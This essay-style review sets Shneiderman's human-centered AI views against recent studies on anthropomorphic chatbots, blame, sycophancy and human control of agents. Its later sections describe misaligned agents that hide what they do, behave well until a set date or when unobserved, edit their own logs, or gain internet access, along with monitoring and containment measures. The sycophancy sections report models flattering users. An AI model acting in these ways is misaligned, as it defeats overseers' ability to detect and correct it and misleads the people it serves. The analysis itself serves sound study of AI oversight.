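Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants read seven or eight pages about AI in human-like or neutral language. In the neutral version of one passage, companies use algorithms to make predictions, while in the human-like version "smart engines" make them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to these rankings or to participants'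 other views of AI. A separate group read warnings about the dangers of AI, and their views did shift, so the method could detect a change. The experiment covered descriptions of AI, not the way chatbots talk, and a single reading session can't rule out a gradual effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that better metaphors will quickly change whom people hold responsible.

People do blame machines, whatever the reason. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers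 calculated it, some of the AI's share went to the victim or to the person who had used the AI, instead of all going to the company that deployed it.

This is good evidence for Shneiderman's underlying worry. Where the law reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, blaming the machine can cost an injured person money. But the experiment didn't compare human-like systems with machine-like ones, so it doesn't show that a different design would help.

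Other experiments suggest that an AI's apparent autonomy affects how people assign responsibility more than its human-likeness does. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), working with an AI shifted responsibility toward the human member of the team. How autonomous the AI seemed helped explain the shift, but how much of a mind people saw in it did not. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held the developer causally responsible when they saw the AI as a main cause. Adding a developer to the scenario lowered their ratings of the human user's role but left their ratings of the AI's role largely unchanged. If these results hold up, they support Shneiderman's long-standing objection to the word "autonomous" more than his objection to "I".

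### Does it make worse chatbots?

Human-like chatbots are hardly worse products by commercial standards. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country survey, 76% of participants wanted future AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used. Lionel Robert, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a company selling a robot that jokes and smiles will beat one selling a plain robot. He added that users' dependence is a problem but "good for business". *Humanizing Machines* (2025) objects more generally, without addressing Shneiderman, that research has dwelt on the harms of human-like design and neglected the contexts in which it might make systems easier to use or help people judge how much to trust them.

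Reminding people that they are talking to a machine has drawbacks too. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants liked a chatbot less, and had less cognitive trust in it (roughly, confidence in its abilities), when it described itself as an AI. Both ratings also fell when it claimed to have a relationship with the user. Shneiderman could reasonably answer that slightly lower trust is sometimes appropriate.

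Popularity is a bad measure of quality when users prefer a chatbot that misleads them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with or flattering its users too much. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One experiment varied flattery and tone separately. Its 804 participants imagined being in a personal conflict where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

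Participants who read a flattering reply rated themselves about 62% more in the right and were about 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattery made them rate themselves 25% more in the right and made them 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Despite this, people trusted the flattering versions more and were more willing to use them again.

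Shneiderman cited the study in his note of March 2026, and was particularly interested in the result that flattery made people less willing to accept responsibility for their actions. His own argument is about a different kind of responsibility, which is who is responsible for what a machine does. The study also gives little support to his case against human-like style, because a machine-like tone didn't protect people from the effects of flattery. Telling them that a reply came from an AI didn't protect them either.

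His case looks stronger when models are trained to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to respond more warmly, using examples meant to keep the same content. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more mistakes than the originals, and the gap was wider when a user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

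| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers also trained three of the models to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. The result also gives some reason to doubt Askell's fear that a less human-like model would stop correcting people, although a colder tone is a much smaller change than turning Claude into a tool.

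The two studies are consistent. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone made no difference to users' judgments when the content of each reply stayed the same, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm made the content worse. Warmth can therefore do harm even if no one mistakes the chatbot for a human, because a model that learns to sound caring may also learn to agree with users. This is the best evidence that human-like design can produce worse products, but the mechanism differs from the one Shneiderman usually describes and doesn't depend on the chatbot calling itself "I".

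Shneiderman's alternative goes well beyond pronouns. In the March 2026 note, he proposed that ChatGPT users start with a request in ordinary language and then refine it on a control panel of buttons, menus and sliders. He said ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about, and the panel would show some of them along with possible goals, tones and formats. He believes this design would remove the suggestion of a human-like agent, give users more control and clarify their responsibility for the results. He gave no test results, though the design would be easy to test against a blank text box. Ibrahim and colleagues also found signs that just instructing a model to be warmer can reduce its accuracy, so a user who picked a friendly tone from Shneiderman's menu might get more wrong answers without knowing why.

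## 2021 to 2026: can people control highly capable or misaligned AI?

In 2021 Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, published a paper on autonomous agents, which Kieslich (2021) summarizes in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*. Hancock expected machines to become truly independent agents in the near future. He saw great promise in this but also "serious, even existential threats", and suggested measures people could take to prepare.

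The journal *Human-Computer Interaction* published several commentaries on the paper. One of them, Harper's *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, takes Hancock's main claim to be that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. Harper knows of no human-factors research that supports this. He argues that a washing machine with intentions would have to be able to refuse the laundry, or decide to be a search engine instead. He also argues that AI products work well because they keep to specific tasks, and gives the example that Siri doesn't drive the car.

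Harper is right that learning doesn't guarantee self-awareness. His argument about specific tasks is weaker now that one language model can search the web, write software and prepare slides. And a machine can do great damage without being self-aware, so the threat could be real even if Hancock was wrong about its source.

Shneiderman has a three-page piece in the same issue. He and Hancock also disagreed about whether machines will leave people anything to do. In HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), Shneiderman looks back on his weekly notes and mentions his eight-part list of experts' exceptional skills. Hancock quoted a version of this list in 2023, which includes memory, perception, social skills and, last, accepting moral and legal responsibility for one's actions. He was unconvinced. He expects these advantages to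 fade, and thinks profit will decide the matter because employers care what work costs, not who does it.

Responsibility differs from the other seven items on the list, which are abilities that a machine might come to match. Becoming more capable would not make a machine answerable in court. But if people can no longer judge the work they answer for, their responsibility is only nominal.

### Can machines exceed human intelligence?

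In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman denied that autonomous machines could surpass or replace people in "intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". He also wrote that computers that use machine learning repeat the past, including its mistakes.

AI's results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with either statement. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The problems were new, so the systems could not simply have repeated old answers.

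The AI systems of 2025 did better on olympiad problems than most of the human contestants, and few people would say that those problems take no meaningful intelligence or creativity. Shneiderman could answer that proving theorems isn't the whole of intelligence, but the part of his claim about intelligence and creativity no longer holds, though the part about responsibility still does.

Shneiderman's program does not require people to be cleverer than their tools. In an exchange that HCI International reprints in part, Mica Endsley, who favors "teammate" as a metaphor for AI, agreed with him that the AI of the time had no teammate-like qualities, but asked whether teaming might become possible or desirable later. Shneiderman argued that people and computers are very different, and that designers who think of supertools will make better use of what computers do distinctively well. That could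 remain true however capable computers become.

Whether people can control such systems is a separate question, and mathematics is an unusually easy case. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Most of the work people give to AI agents can't be checked this way.

### More actions than anyone can review

Hancock observed that an autonomous system can act faster than people can follow unless its designers build in a limit. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper that does not address Shneiderman, explains that agents are useful because a person can set a goal and some constraints and leave the means to the system. Nobody would use a driverless taxi that needed instructions for every turn of the wheel. But the paper also argues that the added autonomy reduces human control, which is the trade-off that Shneiderman's chart was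 supposed to escape.

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. That person can check 120 actions an hour, or 20%, so checking them all would take five people working without breaks. If the agent had to wait for one person to approve each action, it would run at a fifth of its speed. If the same person supervised ten such agents running at full speed, 98% of the actions would go unchecked.

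Shneiderman has a partial answer. According to HCI International, he sorted AI systems by how much harm they can do and how fast they operate, to help decide how much oversight each needs. The same idea could apply to single actions. If only 5% of the agent's 600 actions an hour were hard to undo, one person could check all 30 in 15 minutes. His time frames of control would work the same way, with people making the slower and weightier decisions.

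It is hard to know in advance which actions matter. Deleting a database is easy to flag, but twenty small changes to a program, each harmless alone, might together open a security hole. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes that regulators look at sequences of actions, which would fit this case better than approving steps one at a time. Reviewers may also look for the wrong things. A reviewer with 30 seconds will probably check whether the code runs, and *Human control of AI systems* describes a bias in human supervision toward technical performance at the expense of other risks.

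Competition makes all this worse. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) warns that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and governments may have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to rivals who do. This is close to Hancock's point about profit. It is a more serious objection than the arithmetic because, however good the design, a company that pays five reviewers has to compete with one that pays none. To answer it, Shneiderman has to rely more on the regulators in his governance layers than on his chart.

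Some papers support Shneiderman's view that autonomy is a choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separable from capability. A developer could build a very capable model and give it few permissions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues for the position in its title, though it also describes the spread of language models into robots to make them more autonomous.

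The researcher Ryen White has written that agents will relieve people of breaking a large task into smaller ones. In March 2026, after hearing Shneiderman's keynote at a conference on information seeking, White wrote to him that a key question was how to keep people in control, especially as AI takes on long, complex tasks and new methods appear for coordinating agents. Shneiderman quoted the message in his 155th Note, but responded there only with a general remark that thinking about user interfaces helps clarify theories of information seeking and learning, and benefits users.

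The keynote's main proposal was a control panel for chatbots, with AI setting the defaults and making recommendations. Shneiderman took his examples from websites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels, where people choose from visible options and can easily change their minds. This is a sensible way to begin a task, but a hotel booking takes a few minutes and offers a short list of choices, whereas an agent may work for hours and make choices that no menu designer anticipated. White's question was about those hours, when the panel as Shneiderman describes it would be of little help.

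### Systems that hide what they do

Even a perfect control panel would help only if the system showed people what it was really doing, and researchers who worry about misalignment do not assume that it would. According to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an advanced system with undesirable goals could win people's trust, acquire money and influence important decision-makers, after which human intervention might no longer work. Osogami adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date after its deployment, or misbehave only when its supervisors were unaware. Testing for this in real conditions is dangerous because the harm could be irreversible.

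Shneiderman wants systems to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, the three properties that HFES highlights in its review of his book. An agent of the kind Osogami describes would appear to have all three until people needed to rely on them.

Osogami's examples describe what an agent could do and don't measure how often real agents would behave this way. But even a rare case would be hard for Shneiderman's approach, because a stop button doesn't help people who don't know that something needs to be stopped.

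*Human control of AI systems* cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of the Rio–Paris flight that crashed in 2009, who could not work out what had gone wrong in time to fix it. A system that concealed the cause of a failure would be harder to diagnose than those machines, which concealed nothing.

### "Only people have intentions"

Shneiderman does not appear to have replied to the argument about hidden misalignment. He comes closest in the 155th Note, where he quotes his correspondence with Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information. He wrote to Shah that people have goals, intentions and desires, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the word "agent" for many misconceptions.

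Shah accepted this as a description of what machines are, but thought it "may understate the practical stakes". Shah argued that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency. Shah nevertheless said that "supertool" captured the point well. That seems generous, since the word suggests a very powerful hammer, and Shah wasn't worried about power. Shah made a better, practical suggestion to hold a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt. Shneiderman's panel would be an obvious entry.

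Other scholars share Shneiderman's dislike of the vocabulary of agency. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle blame technology companies for hype about models with "increasing agency" and dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

These arguments don't rule out misalignment, because engineers can define it by behavior. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will find another attack if its opponent blocks the first. Likewise, a system is misaligned if it keeps working toward results that its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Osogami's agent, which behaves well until a set date, would be just as dangerous if Shneiderman is right that it has no intentions.

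Shneiderman's account of what can go wrong nearly covers misaligned AI. His article *Human Responsibility for Autonomous Agents* lists design errors, software bugs, designers' mistaken assumptions, unanticipated human actions and interference from other computer systems. A tendency that developers accidentally trained into a model could count as the result of a mistaken assumption. But the list omits faults that also defeat the checks meant to find them. A misaligned model might behave better when it is being tested, which bugs don't usually do.

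### "Vague threats" and specific tasks

In November 2023 Shneiderman praised President Biden's executive order on AI for moving the debate away from "long-term worries and vague threats" and toward practical steps against near-term harm. He liked its 90-plus tasks for federal agencies, mostly due within 60 to 180 days. He complained that the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 nations agreed to that month at Britain's AI Safety Summit, did not specify "who does what by when". He noted that the declaration avoided "extinction" rhetoric, and he allowed that both approaches might be necessary.

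These remarks about policy are a fair complaint about vagueness, but they do not argue that AI could not cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the danger seriously and sets a similar standard for those who warn of it. They should explain how a system's abilities and permissions could lead to serious harm, why it would become misaligned and why the safeguards would fail. Anyone who predicts the end of humanity must also explain why survival or recovery would be impossible. The example of an agent that waits for a set date meets part of this standard because it explains how testing could fail, but it does not explain how that failure would lead to disaster.

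A badly described threat may still be real, however, and short-term tasks can address long-term worries. The order that Shneiderman praised called for guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, which is one way to look for misalignment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Shneiderman also hoped that Britain's planned AI Safety Institute "could become a positive force for evaluations and research". The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since tested many leading models.

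Shneiderman was also concerned about the AI products of the time. HCI International records that in 2023 he sided with people who wanted to pause the dissemination of ChatGPT while its development continued. Such a pause protects the public from a finished product but does not address a model that causes problems in the laboratory.

By 2026 the long-term worry had reached Shneiderman's own field, human-computer interaction. Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup for June 29, 2026*, expects superintelligence around 2030 and asks how people could stay in control of something that can do everything better than the most talented human. Shneiderman does not appear to have addressed that question in print.

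### Audits and off switches

Shneiderman's remedy is still audit trails and independent oversight, which he recommended again in his 2023 remarks. Early readers mostly wanted more measures of this kind. Issues in Science and Technology published responses to his 2021 essay as *Maintaining Control Over AI* (2021), in which one contributor asked for formal impact assessments before deployment, with public reports. None of the contributors asked what happens if an AI system misleads its auditors.

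An audit trail would need some changes to cope with that. According to Taylor's review in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman's book considers who should see the records and how to prevent falsification. Preventing falsification is harder when an agent with access to a computer could edit its own log. The obvious precaution is to keep the log where the agent can't reach it. Even an accurate log may record every action without explaining any of them.

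Testing could fill part of the gap. Investigators could give an agent matched tasks, suggest in half of them that nobody is watching, and compare its behavior. A consistent difference would be hard to explain away, although a single odd action would prove little. This approach fits Shneiderman's preference for experiments over assurances. Outsiders could run such comparisons if companies gave them access, though an agent waiting until a set date to misbehave might still pass.

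*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that restrictions set in advance can block dangerous actions without anyone having to recognize each one. The cap on total doses in Shneiderman's pain-medication example is such a restriction, and it limits the harm from a faulty algorithm as well as from a desperate patient.

After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This system is close to the control center Shneiderman has advocated since 2020. If an agent took 600 actions an hour, for example, it would take about six more before it stopped, which is tolerable unless one of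 them is irreversible. Someone still has to notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, so the people in charge rely partly on AI to learn whether their controls work.

His proposals for institutions have also made progress, although there is no evidence that he influenced the result. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments correspond to two of Shneiderman's four layers, company safety culture and independent external review. They are voluntary, and auditors a company hires are less independent than auditors a regulator appoints. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring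 auditors, so the first audits may begin before the companies have agreed what to measure.
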